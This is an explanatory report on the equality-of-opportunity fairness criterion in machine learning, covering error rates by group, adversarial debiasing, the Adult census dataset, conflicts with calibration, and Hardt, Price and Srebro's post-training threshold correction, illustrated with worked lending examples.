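# Equality of Opportunity as a Training Objective: The Criterion of Hardt, Price and Srebro and Its Adversarial Implementations

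## What are error rates across groups, and how can two networks be trained against each other?

In machine learning, equality of opportunity is a test of fairness for systems that accept some people and refuse others. A system passes if it accepts the people who deserve acceptance at the same rate in every protected group, such as women and men. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed the test in 2016 in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, along with a way to adjust an already trained system so that it passes. Other researchers soon made passing the test a goal of training itself. They added a second neural network, the adversary, and trained it to predict a person's group from what the first network produces, while training the first network to make that prediction fail.

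### A lender's decisions, counted by group

The standard example is a bank that decides on loans. For each applicant, the bank has a list of features X, such as income and payment history. The true label Y is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if the applicant would default. Nobody knows Y when the bank decides, but the bank has records of past borrowers that include both X and Y. Supervised learning uses these labelled records to build a rule that predicts Y from X. The protected attribute A, such as sex or race, defines the groups whose treatment by the bank is to be compared.

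Most of these rules work in two steps. A model first computes a score R, here an estimate of the probability of repayment. The bank then picks a threshold t and lends to everyone whose score is above it, so the decision Ŷ is 1 when R > t and 0 otherwise. The best t depends on what mistakes cost. In *Attacking discrimination with smarter machine learning*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Hardt suppose that a repaid loan earns the bank 300 dollars and a default costs it 700. A loan to someone who repays with probability p then earns 300p − 700(1 − p) dollars on average, which is positive only when p exceeds 0.7. If the score is accurate, 0.7 is therefore the most profitable threshold. With a lower threshold, the bank would lend to more people who repay and also to more who default.

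A confusion matrix counts how often decisions and true labels agree. Take two invented groups of 100 applicants each, and suppose that the outcome is known even for the people whom the bank turned away:

| | A = 0: accepted | A = 0: refused | A = 1: accepted | A = 1: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay (Y = 1) | 40 | 10 | 24 | 16 |
| Would default (Y = 0) | 10 | 40 | 6 | 54 |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with Y = 1 whom the bank accepts. It is 40 out of 50, or 80%, in the first group and 24 out of 40, or 60%, in the second. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people with Y = 0 whom the bank accepts. It is 10 out of 50, or 20%, in the first group and 6 out of 60, or 10%, in the second. The TPR gap is the absolute difference between the two true positive rates, here 20 percentage points. A reliable borrower in the second group is twice as likely to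 be refused a loan as one in the first, 40% against 20%. Overall accuracy is nearly the same in both groups, since the bank decides correctly for 80 people in the first and 78 in the second.

In this report, Y = 1 is the favourable label, which marks a person as deserving the benefit. Some work on credit instead codes default as the "positive" class, which swaps the meaning of the two rates. According to the textbook chapter *Classification*, this is a frequent source of confusion.

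Gaps of this kind arise in real lending data even when everyone faces the same threshold. In the full version of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro examined 301,536 credit scores from 2003. In their study, a defaulter was anyone who fell 90 days or more behind on a debt within the next 18 to 24 months. Lenders commonly require a score of 620 for their best rates. At that cut-off, Black people who did not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian people who did not.

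### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", the remedy of deleting A from the features, because the other features can still be used to predict A. They call these ways of predicting the protected attribute redundant encodings. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, a paper on proxies in lending and similar fields, gives ZIP codes, surnames and occupations as examples.

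Many features that each reveal little about a person's group can together reveal it almost completely. Suppose a feature follows a bell curve with the same spread in each of two equally large groups, and the two centres lie a fifth of a standard deviation apart. The best possible guess at a person's group from this feature alone is right 54% of the time. With 100 such features, independent within each group, the best guess is right 84% of the time, and with 400 it is right 98% of the time. If A helps to predict repayment, a model trained on those 400 features can gain nearly all of that help without receiving A. The chapter *Classification* makes the same argument and concludes that in large feature spaces the attribute is generally redundant, so deleting it leaves an essentially equivalent classifier.

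Deleting every feature that carries information about the group is not practical either. Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) point out in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* that, with enough features, any protected class can be expected to be predictable from the whole set, so banning such features would rule out most learned models. They also describe a bank that lends in one mostly white and one mostly Black ZIP code. Its rule uses a feature that reveals race, but its decisions do not follow race. The relevant measure is therefore how much information about the group remains in what the model computes.

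### Losses, gradients and representations

Training a model means reducing its loss, a number that measures how bad the model's scores are on the training records. For labels with two values, the usual loss is cross-entropy. A person with Y = 1 adds −log R to it, and a person with Y = 0 adds −log(1 − R). A borrower who repaid (Y = 1) adds 0.11 if the model's score was 0.9 but 2.30 if it was 0.1, so confident mistakes add the most to the loss.

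The scores depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient lists, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed a little. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the gradient again on a fresh batch of records, and repeats this many thousands of times. This requires a loss that varies smoothly with the weights, but the decision Ŷ jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and is flat everywhere else. Training therefore uses the score R, and the threshold is applied afterwards.

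A neural network computes its score R in layers. The early layers, called the encoder, turn the features X into a list of numbers H, called the representation, and the last layers turn H into R. No one decides in advance what the numbers in H stand for, because training adjusts the encoder to lower the loss. An organisation can share H with others, who train models on it for their own purposes. If H reveals a person's group, all of those models can use that information.

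### Training one network against another

Any difference between groups in a model's decisions helps an observer guess the group. In the invented bank above, someone who sees only the decisions can guess "first group" for every accepted applicant and "second group" for every refused one. That guess is right for 50 people in the first group and 70 in the second, or 120 out of 200, while flipping a coin would be right for about 100. In *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, Feldman and colleagues (2014) used this reasoning to prove that if a decision rule accepts one group at well below the other's rate, the features it uses also predict the group, with an error below a bound that they calculate. In the adversarial methods, the observer is a neural network that is trained alongside the model.

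The technique comes from image generation. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial data from random noise and a second learns to tell them from real data. Each improves in response to the other until, ideally, the second can do no better than chance. Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*, put the same contest to another use. They work on particle physics, where a classifier's output should not depend on unknown conditions of the experiment, and they note that this is mathematically the same demand as fairness towards a protected attribute. Their objective, in the notation used here, is

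$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\phi}\;\; L_Y(\theta)\;-\;\lambda\,L_A(\theta,\phi)$$

The first network, the predictor, has weights θ, and the adversary has weights φ. The first term is the predictor's loss in predicting Y from X. The second contains the adversary's loss in predicting A from the predictor's score R. Because the second term has a minus sign, maximizing over φ reduces the adversary's loss, which trains it to predict A as accurately as it can. Minimizing over θ trains the predictor to make its own loss small and the adversary's loss large.

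The number λ ≥ 0 sets the relative weight of these aims. At λ = 0 the predictor trains as if there were no adversary. At a very large λ almost only concealment matters, and a predictor can achieve that perfectly by giving every applicant the same score, which is useless to the bank. Practical values lie in between, and whoever trains the model has to search for them.

Training alternates between the two networks. The adversary first takes one or more gradient steps to improve its guesses while the predictor is frozen. The predictor then takes a step that lowers its own loss and raises the adversary's while the adversary is frozen (many implementations do this by reversing the sign of a gradient). The cycle repeats on new batches. In a small artificial example from Louppe and colleagues, the predictor became less accurate at first as the adversary's loss rose, then regained some of its accuracy.

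An adversary without any information can only predict each group's share of the population, which puts a ceiling on its loss. With two groups of equal size, the ceiling is a cross-entropy of log 2, about 0.69. If even the best possible adversary can do no better, R and A are statistically independent. Louppe and colleagues proved that a solution of the min-max problem that reaches both this ceiling and the lowest possible prediction loss is an optimal classifier and independent of A. The proof assumes that both networks can represent whatever functions they need. It does not show that the alternating steps reach such a solution, and the paper leaves that question open when the adversary takes only a finite number of steps per round.

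Often no such solution exists. When groups repay at different rates and the features reflect this difference, the most accurate score will contain some information about group membership, and removing that information makes the predictor less accurate. The result also depends on the adversary's input and on whose data it receives. Some methods give it the score R and others the representation H. For equality of opportunity, it receives data only for people with the favourable label.

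### The Adult census data

Most experiments with these methods use a public extract of US census data in place of loan records. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996), donated by Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi, holds 48,842 records from 1994 with 14 features, including age, education, occupation, weekly working hours, race and sex. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. High income replaces repayment as Y = 1, and sex is the usual protected attribute. The "relationship" feature includes the values "Husband" and "Wife", so deleting the sex column does very little to hide a person's sex.

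In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues traced the records to the Current Population Survey and counted more than 300 fairness papers that had used them. Adult is still one of the two most common datasets in the literature covered by *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025).

In the cleaned version of 45,222 records, by the counts in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation* (2019), 9,539 of 30,527 men earn more than 50,000 dollars, or 31%, against 1,669 of 14,695 women, or 11%. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, give the confusion matrices of an ordinary model, without any adversary, on the test records:

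| | High earners the model recognizes (TPR) | Others it marks as high earners (FPR) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 325 of 590 (55%) | 120 of 4,831 (2.5%) | 93% |
| Men | 2,062 of 3,256 (63%) | 697 of 7,604 (9.2%) | 83% |

The model is more accurate for women than for men, but it misses a larger share of the women who earn over 50,000 dollars than of the men who do. Ding and colleagues attribute the high accuracy to the income cut-off. In 1994, 50,000 dollars was the 89th percentile of women's incomes, so a model that answered "no" for every woman would be right about 89% of the time.

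The small number of high-earning women also makes the TPR gap hard to measure. With 590 of them in the test set, sampling error alone can shift the women's TPR by about four points in either direction. In *FFB*, a benchmark of fairness methods, Han, Chi and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary model ten times with different random splits of the data and found a mean gap of 7.9 points with a standard deviation of 2.9. An advantage of one or two points on a single split is therefore weak evidence that one method is better than another.

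The cut-off also affects how much accuracy is lost when a model is made fairer. Fabris and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets*, call the prediction task contrived and the 50,000-dollar line arbitrary. When Ding and colleagues rebuilt the data with other cut-offs, equalizing true positive rates reduced accuracy significantly more near 25,000 dollars, close to the median income, than near 50,000. A small loss of accuracy on Adult is therefore weak evidence that a method would lose as little accuracy for a lender when most applicants repay.

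## What does equality of opportunity require, and why does it look only at positive examples?

The hypothetical bank accepts 50% of its first group and 30% of its second, with true positive rates of 80% and 60% and false positive rates of 20% and 10%. Three common fairness criteria differ in which of these rates must be equal across the two groups.

| Criterion | As independence | As rates |
|---|---|---|
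| Demographic parity | $\hat Y \perp A$ | $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)$ |
| Equalized odds | $\hat Y \perp A \mid Y$ | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=y,A=1)$ for both $y=0$ and $y=1$ |
| Equality of opportunity | $\hat Y \perp A \mid Y=1$ | $P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=0)=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=1)$ |

The sign ⊥ means statistical independence, so knowing A doesn't help in guessing Ŷ. Demographic parity requires independence across all applicants, so the groups' acceptance rates must match. Equalized odds requires it separately among people who would repay and among those who would default, so both the true positive rates and the false positive rates must match. Equality of opportunity requires it only among people who would repay, so only the true positive rates must match. The bank in the invented example fails all three criteria.

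A simple identity links these rates. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members with Y = 1, and let q be its acceptance rate. Everyone the bank accepts would either repay or default, so for each group a

$$q_a = p_a\,\mathrm{TPR}_a + (1-p_a)\,\mathrm{FPR}_a$$

For the bank, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 in the first group and 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.3 in the second.

### The case against demographic parity

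Many earlier papers on fair learning aimed at demographic parity. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro raised two objections to it, which they credited to a 2012 paper by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues.

One problem with demographic parity is that a decision-maker can satisfy it by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. Suppose the bank accepts 40 people from each group. In the first, it picks 40 who will all repay. In the second, where it has few past records, it picks 40 at random, and on average 16 of them repay and 24 default. The acceptance rate is 40% in both groups, but an applicant who would repay has an 80% chance of a loan in the first group and a 40% chance in the second. Hardt and colleagues point out that this can happen unintentionally, because a model trained on little data about one group will tend to behave this way.

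The other objection is that even a perfect predictor can violate demographic parity. A bank that predicted repayment perfectly would lend to the 50 people in the first group who will repay and the 40 in the second. To satisfy demographic parity, it would have to refuse ten reliable borrowers in the first group or lend to ten people in the second who will default. If the bank earns 300 dollars on a repaid loan and loses 700 on a default, refusing the ten reliable borrowers is cheaper. A perfect predictor always satisfies equalized odds and equality of opportunity, because its true positive rate is 100% and its false positive rate is 0% in every group.

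This second argument is weaker when the features do not determine who will repay, because the criterion never rules out a perfect model but can make an imperfect one less accurate. *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints* (2021) proves that for some distributions of this kind, no predictor that satisfies equality of opportunity is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. Suppose two groups are the same size, 90% of people repay in the first and 10% in the second, and the features reveal nothing beyond the group. A bank that accepts everyone in the first group and refuses everyone in the second is right 90% of the time. Under equality of opportunity, the bank must accept the same share of both groups, since it cannot tell who will repay within a group, and it is then right half the time whatever share it picks.

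Demographic parity also has the practical advantage that an auditor can check it without knowing anyone's true label, as Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) stress in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. They cite an assessment framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that calls for such a check when organisations use profiling to select people for investigation. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers demographic parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where a law may require proportional numbers, but hard to justify in predicting which defendants will reoffend.

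### Who has a claim, and what stays open

Equality of opportunity covers only people with Y = 1, which Hardt and colleagues think of as the "advantaged" outcome, such as repaying a loan or earning a promotion. People who would default have no claim to a loan, so the criterion doesn't limit how often the bank lends to them by mistake. People who would repay are entitled only to the same approval rate as their counterparts in the other group. A bank that refuses everybody therefore satisfies the criterion, because the true positive rate is zero in both groups.

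Any decision rule that meets equalized odds also meets equality of opportunity, so the best rule under equality of opportunity is at least as profitable as the best under equalized odds. The difference is largest when the score predicts better in one group than in another. Under equalized odds, the bank cannot benefit from knowing more about the well-predicted group, because both error rates there have to match those in the group it predicts worst. If only the true positive rates have to match, the bank can make fewer bad loans in the well-predicted group and more in the other.

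The credit scores from 2003 give an idea of the sums involved. In the full version of *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt and colleagues considered a lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, and chose the most profitable thresholds under each rule:

| Rule | Share of the maximum profit |
|---|---|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equality of opportunity | 92.8% |
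| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equality of opportunity cost the lender less than a quarter of what demographic parity did. The score was most accurate for white people, which explains much of the difference in cost between equality of opportunity and equalized odds. Black people who did not default qualified less easily than others under a single threshold, but more easily under demographic parity.

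Because the criterion leaves false positive rates free, people who will default get loans more easily if they belong to a group that the score predicts poorly. Hardt and colleagues defend this on grounds of incentives. The lender bears the cost of these bad loans and, unlike the applicants, can pay for better data.

The false positive rates can end up far apart. Bargh and colleagues give a hypothetical bank that selects mortgage applications for closer examination, with experienced and younger workers as the two groups:

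| | Experienced workers | Younger workers |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay on time | 2,000 | 200 |
| Selected among these (TPR) | 1,400 (70%) | 140 (70%) |
| Would not repay on time | 4,000 | 1,800 |
| Selected among these (FPR) | 400 (10%) | 460 (26%) |
| Selected in total | 1,800 (30%) | 600 (30%) |

The TPR gap is zero, so the bank satisfies equality of opportunity exactly. Yet among applicants who would not repay, younger workers are more than twice as likely to be selected as experienced ones. Of the selected applicants, 78% of the experienced workers would repay, but only 23% of the younger ones. If the bank lent to every selected applicant on the earlier terms, it would earn 140,000 dollars from the experienced workers and lose 280,000 on the younger ones. The criterion permits this rule, though few lenders would choose it.

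### When demographic parity can hold as well

The same bank also satisfies demographic parity, since it selects 30% of each group. Equality of opportunity and demographic parity can therefore hold together even though the base rates, 33% and 10%, are far apart. According to the identity above, a shared acceptance rate q and a shared true positive rate give each group the false positive rate

$$\mathrm{FPR}_a = \frac{q - p_a\,\mathrm{TPR}}{1-p_a}$$

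This has a solution if q is large enough to cover the people the bank must accept in each group and small enough that no false positive rate exceeds 1. If the decisions are better than a lottery, the false positive rate is higher in the group with the lower base rate, as it was for the younger workers.

Equalized odds leaves no such freedom. If both groups share the same TPR and the same FPR, subtracting one group's identity from the other's shows that their acceptance rates are equal only when

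$$(p_0-p_1)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})=0$$

Bargh and colleagues conclude that equalized odds and demographic parity can both hold only if the base rates are equal or the decisions are no better than random selection. With a true positive rate of 70% and a false positive rate of 30% in both groups, the bank in their example would select 43% of the experienced workers and 34% of the younger ones. To equalize these shares while keeping equalized odds, it would have to make the true positive rate equal to the false positive rate, for example by selecting a random 30% of all applicants.

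### Which label is the favourable one?

Equality of opportunity depends on the assumption that people prefer one label to the other. *Disparate Conditional Prediction in Multiclass Classifiers* (2022) notes that equalized odds was defined without this assumption. Someone has to decide which true label gives a person a claim to the preferred prediction, and the papers on adversarial training do not all make the same choice.

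*Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations* (Beutel, Chen and colleagues, 2017) discusses a hypothetical system that detects dangerous content, with the content's topic as the protected attribute. It uses Y = 1 to mean "not dangerous", so harmless posts must have the same chance of passing whatever their topic. The model can still use signs of danger that are specific to a topic, such as particular slurs. Hardt and colleagues also use Y = 1 for the deserving cases.

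LAFTR reverses the coding. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018) take Y = 0 as the advantaged outcome and say that this loses no generality. That is mathematically correct, because the labels can be swapped. But if someone applies their formula unchanged to data in which 1 marks the benefit, it equalizes the false positive rates and leaves the true positive rates free. For example, Bargh and colleagues give another rule for the mortgage bank, with a false positive rate of 30% and an acceptance rate of 35% in both groups, but true positive rates of 45% for experienced workers and 80% for younger ones. The unchanged formula would detect no violation, although the acceptance rates for reliable borrowers in the two groups differ by 35 percentage points.

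The choice of favourable label also matters on real data. Beutel and colleagues trained an ordinary model on the Adult records ten times. On average, the gap between men and women was 5.9 points among people earning over 50,000 dollars and 10.8 points among the rest, so the same model looks almost twice as unfair if low income is the favourable label.

The prediction task alone does not determine which error rate to equalize, because the same prediction can lead to a penalty or to help. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending, with Y = 1 meaning that the person reoffends. When a high score leads to harsher treatment, the people with a claim to leniency are those who will not reoffend, so the false positive rate should be equal across groups. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as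 likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not. Chouldechova contrasts this with the PCRA, a tool in the US federal courts that is meant to direct efforts to reduce risk, so a high score can bring a benefit. The people with a claim to help are then those who would otherwise reoffend, so the true positive rate should be equal.

### More than two classes

Many tasks have no single favourable label. For example, a model that predicts people's professions from their biographies chooses among dozens of classes, none of which is a reward. *Optimising Equal Opportunity Fairness in Model Training* (2022) therefore extends the criterion to every class y, requiring that the share of people truly in y whom the model places in y be the same across groups. With two classes, the extended criterion is equalized odds, because correctly classifying the same share of people with Y = 1 in each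 group gives equal true positive rates, and doing so for people with Y = 0 gives equal false positive rates.

Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2022), in *Towards Equal Opportunity Fairness through Adversarial Learning*, call equality of opportunity and equalized odds equivalent in the multi-class setting too. With three or more classes, this depends on how equalized odds is defined. *Blackbox Post-Processing for Multiclass Fairness* (2022) and *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) both treat the criteria as distinct. Multi-class equality of opportunity requires only that the rates of correct answers match across groups, while full equalized odds also requires each kind of mistake to be equally common. A model that recognizes 80% of surgeons of either sex, but mistakes the remaining women for nurses and the remaining men for physicians, would satisfy equality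 of opportunity for surgeons but not full equalized odds.

The wider definition affects how to read published results. Han, Baldwin and Cohn measure unfairness as the root mean square of the TPR gaps across classes. They do this even for detecting positive and negative sentiment in tweets, a task with only two classes. Their "equal opportunity" figure for that task therefore measures equalized odds, and a model could score poorly on it even if both groups have the same TPR on the positive class.

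### One threshold, the average score or every score

So far the criterion has applied to decisions. It can also apply to the score R, in two stricter or looser forms that authors do not always distinguish from the original:

- **Equal rates at one threshold:** $P(R>t\mid Y=1,A=0)=P(R>t\mid Y=1,A=1)$ for the threshold t that the bank uses. This is equality of opportunity as defined above.
- **Equal mean scores:** $E[R\mid Y=1,A=0]=E[R\mid Y=1,A=1]$. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, call this balance for the positive class.
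- **Equal score distributions:** $R \perp A \mid Y=1$, which makes the true positive rates match at every threshold.

Equal distributions guarantee both of the other conditions, but neither of those guarantees the other. Suppose every reliable borrower in the first group scores 0.75, while in the second group half of them score 0.95 and half 0.55:

| Reliable borrowers | Mean score | Accepted at t = 0.5 | Accepted at t = 0.7 | Accepted at t = 0.8 |
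|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.75 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Second group | 0.75 | 100% | 50% | 50% |

The two groups have equal mean scores, but the second group's acceptance rate is 50 percentage points lower than the first's at a threshold of 0.7 and 50 points higher at 0.8. If the upper half of the second group scored 0.99 instead of 0.95, the means would differ, but all the acceptance rates in the table would stay the same.

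For scores between 0 and 1, the mean among reliable borrowers equals the true positive rate averaged over all thresholds:

$$E[R\mid Y=1,A=a]=\int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}_a(t)\,dt$$

Equal means therefore guarantee only that gaps in one direction cancel gaps in the other, so a bank with a fixed threshold may still have a gap at that threshold. Equal distributions matter most when the threshold may vary, for instance because the bank lends less in a recession or because several lenders buy the same score and set their own thresholds.

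### Does calibration stand in the way?

A score is calibrated within groups if, in each group, a fraction r of the people who receive a score of r have Y = 1. Without this property, a score of 0.7 would mean different chances of repayment in the two groups, and a loan officer would have a reason to consider the applicant's group. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a calibrated score can have the same mean in both groups among positives, and also among negatives, only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

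The proof needs little more than an average. In a calibrated score, a group's mean score equals its base rate. If m₁ is the mean among people who would repay and m₀ the mean among those who would default, then

$$p_a m_1+(1-p_a)m_0=p_a, \qquad\text{so}\qquad m_0=\frac{p_a}{1-p_a}\,(1-m_1)$$

If both groups have the same m₁ and m₀ but different base rates, the second equation holds for both only when m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0, which is perfect prediction.

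Equality of opportunity removes the requirement that m₀ be equal across groups, which resolves the contradiction. With the invented bank's base rates of 50% and 40%, a calibrated score can average 0.7 among reliable borrowers in both groups. The mean among defaulters, m₀, is then 0.3 in the first group and 0.2 in the second.

This combination can still make scores much less accurate. In *On Fairness and Calibration*, Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017) assume that each group already has the best possible calibrated score. Equalizing the mean scores among positives then requires making the score worse for the group it serves better. They replace the scores of randomly chosen members of that group with the group's base rate, and prove that no other calibrated way of equalizing the means makes fewer errors. Suppose reliable borrowers average 0.75 in the first group and 0.65 in the second,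 and the first group's base rate is 0.5. To bring 0.75 down to 0.65, the bank would have to replace the scores of 40% of the first group's applicants with 0.5, regardless of how likely each is to repay.

On the Adult data, Pleiss and colleagues equalized the mean scores of high-earning men and women in this way, but the gap in false positives grew. On the COMPAS data, they tried to equalize the mean scores of people who did not reoffend but could not, because matching the worse-served group would have required a score for the other group that was worse than no information. Equalizing a single error rate is thus compatible with calibration in principle, but sometimes impossible with the available data.

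For decisions, Chouldechova obtained a parallel result. It replaces calibration with equal precision, where precision is the share of accepted people who have Y = 1. Her equation, with 1 − FNR written as TPR, is

$$\mathrm{FPR}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\mathrm{precision}}{\mathrm{precision}}\cdot\mathrm{TPR}$$

If precision and the true positive rate are both 80% in each of the invented bank's two groups, the false positive rates must be 20% and 13%. Equal precision therefore rules out equalized odds when base rates differ, but it is compatible with equality of opportunity. In the COMPAS data, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Even a tool with equal precision and equal true positive rates would have given Black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants.

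A bank that does not insist on equal precision can keep a calibrated score and equalize the true positive rates of its decisions afterwards, with a separate threshold for each group. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) shows that a calibrated score can also lead a rational decision-maker who ignores group membership to decisions whose false positive and false negative rates are each the same across groups, although precision will then differ between them.

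The strictest version of the criterion, equal score distributions among positives, is much harder to reconcile with calibration. In a calibrated group with base rate p, the share of all members with a given positive score r equals the share of positives with that score multiplied by p/r. If the distributions among positives are the same in both groups, every positive score must be less common in the group with the lower base rate, by the ratio of the two base rates. The rest of that group must score exactly zero. For base rates of 50% and 40%, that is at least a fifth of the second group, and the bank would have to be certain that all of them will default. Lenders rarely have such certainty, so a score that meets the strictest version will usually be miscalibrated in at least one group.

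## How did Hardt, Price and Srebro meet the criterion after training?

In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro left training unchanged because altering it might complicate an existing process. They added a step after training that turns the model's output into new decisions satisfying equality of opportunity or equalized odds.

The new decision, Ỹ, may depend only on the model's output, the applicant's group A, and chance, such as a coin flip. Hardt and colleagues call such a rule a derived predictor. To build one, the bank needs only the frequency of each combination of output, group and true label among past applicants. With two groups and a yes-or-no output, that is eight numbers. The bank doesn't need the features X or any knowledge of how the model works. It needs the true labels only to build the rule, but it has to know A for every later applicant.

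### Correcting yes-or-no decisions

Suppose first that the bank has kept only the model's decisions Ŷ and not its scores. A derived predictor then has no way to tell one accepted applicant in a group from another, or one refused applicant from another. All it can do is set four probabilities. Let $p_{1a}$ be the chance of a loan for someone in group a whom the model accepted, and $p_{0a}$ the chance for someone in that group whom it refused. The new rates are

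$$\widetilde{\mathrm{TPR}}_a=p_{1a}\,\mathrm{TPR}_a+p_{0a}\,(1-\mathrm{TPR}_a),\qquad \widetilde{\mathrm{FPR}}_a=p_{1a}\,\mathrm{FPR}_a+p_{0a}\,(1-\mathrm{FPR}_a)$$

Both rates are linear in the four probabilities, and so is the bank's expected profit or loss. Finding the best rule is therefore a linear program, a type of problem that standard software solves almost instantly at this size. Equality of opportunity adds one equality constraint, that the new true positive rates match. Equalized odds adds a second, that the new false positive rates match too. (Hardt and colleagues write each group's rates as a pair γ with the false positive rate first. Their text places the constraint for equality of opportunity on the first components, which is a slip, since the true positive rate comes second.)

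The invented bank from earlier has true positive rates of 80% in the first group and 60% in the second, and false positive rates of 20% and 10%. It can equalize the true positive rates by rejecting a random quarter of the people it accepted in the first group, since three quarters of 80% is 60%. Or it can accept a random half of the people it rejected in the second group, which adds half of the remaining 40% and raises that group's rate to 80%. The profits below assume 100 applicants in each group, a gain of 300 dollars on each repaid loan and a loss of 700 dollars on each default.

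| Rule | TPR, first / second group | FPR, first / second group | Profit in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 80% / 60% | 20% / 10% | 8,000 |
| Turn away a random quarter of those accepted in the first group | 60% / 60% | 15% / 10% | 6,750 |
| Accept a random half of those refused in the second group | 80% / 80% | 20% / 55% | −8,500 |
| Best rule under equalized odds | 62.5% / 62.5% | 15.6% / 15.6% | 4,844 |

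The second group's refused applicants include 16 people who would repay and 54 who would default. A lottery among them approves 8 who would repay and 27 who would default, which raises the group's false positive rate from 10% to 55%. Turning people away in the first group incurs a much smaller loss, and it is also the solution of the linear program for equality of opportunity. But it closes the gap by taking loans by lot from ten reliable borrowers in the first group, without giving a loan to anyone else in the second.

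Under equalized odds, the bank's best option is to keep 78% of the accepted applicants in the first group, and to keep all the accepted applicants in the second group while adding one in sixteen of those it refused. The extra constraint costs the bank another 1,900 dollars.

The two criteria can be compared on a graph with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. The pairs of rates that a group can reach form a parallelogram. Two of its corners are (0, 0), where the bank refuses everyone, and (1, 1), where it accepts everyone. The other two are the rates of the original decisions and the rates when those decisions are reversed. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, which must lie where the two parallelograms overlap. Equality of opportunity requires only that the two groups' points be at the same height.

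### Correcting a score

A bank that has kept the score R can do better than a lottery by turning away the accepted applicants who are least likely to repay. Lowering the threshold from the top of the scale to the bottom moves a group's pair of rates from (0, 0) to (1, 1) along the group's ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. The better the score separates repayers from defaulters, the closer the curve comes to the upper left corner, where everyone who repays gets a loan and nobody else does.

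To satisfy equality of opportunity, the bank draws a horizontal line across the plot and takes the point where each group's curve meets it. Each point corresponds to a threshold, usually a different one for each group. If the curves are continuous, they meet every horizontal line and the bank doesn't need to randomize. A coarse score can make the curves jump. Suppose half of a group's reliable borrowers score 0.9, 30% score 0.7 and the rest score 0.4. Thresholds alone can then give only true positive rates of 0%, 50%, 80% or 100%. To reach 65%, the bank would accept everyone who scores 0.9 and a random half of those who score 0.7.

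The last step is to choose the height of the line. When the curves are concave, as they usually are, each group's loss is a convex function of its true positive rate, so it falls to a single minimum and then rises. The total loss has the same shape, so a simple search finds the best height. It compares two candidate rates, discards the part of the range beyond the worse one, and repeats.

At the most profitable shared true positive rate, the lender is usually stricter than profit alone would justify in one group and more lenient in the other. Suppose the invented bank has a calibrated score and a break-even point of 0.7, and its best thresholds are 0.75 in the first group and 0.646 in the second. Raising both true positive rates by another percentage point would earn about 33 dollars in the first group and lose about 33 in the second, so the bank has no reason to change the rates.

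Equalized odds is harder to reach with thresholds alone, because the two curves may cross only at the end points, where everyone or no one gets a loan. Hardt and colleagues solve this by mixing two thresholds within a group. Applicants above the higher threshold get a loan, those below the lower one don't, and those in between get one with a fixed probability. Mixing can move a group to points below its own curve but never above it. So at each false positive rate, the group for which the score works worst limits the true positive rate that all groups can share.

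The open-source toolkit Fairlearn includes a version of this procedure, and its option for equal false negative rates is equivalent to equality of opportunity. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, ran the tool under demographic parity and equalized odds and got different results from otherwise identical runs until he also fixed the random seed for the coin flips.

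Narla's results also suggest an estimation problem. The correction reduced the gap in acceptance rates in nine of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where that gap was initially large. In the other five, it did so only when he either set a minimum group size or chose the thresholds on records not used in training. Hardt and colleagues set this problem aside by assuming that the bank knows the frequencies exactly.

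### When is a correction as good as any other method?

A derived predictor ignores everything about an applicant except the score and the group, so one might expect a method that uses all the features to do better. Hardt and colleagues proved that it cannot if the score is ideal. The ideal score, which statisticians call the Bayes optimal regressor, is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group:

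$$R^*=P(Y=1\mid X,A)$$

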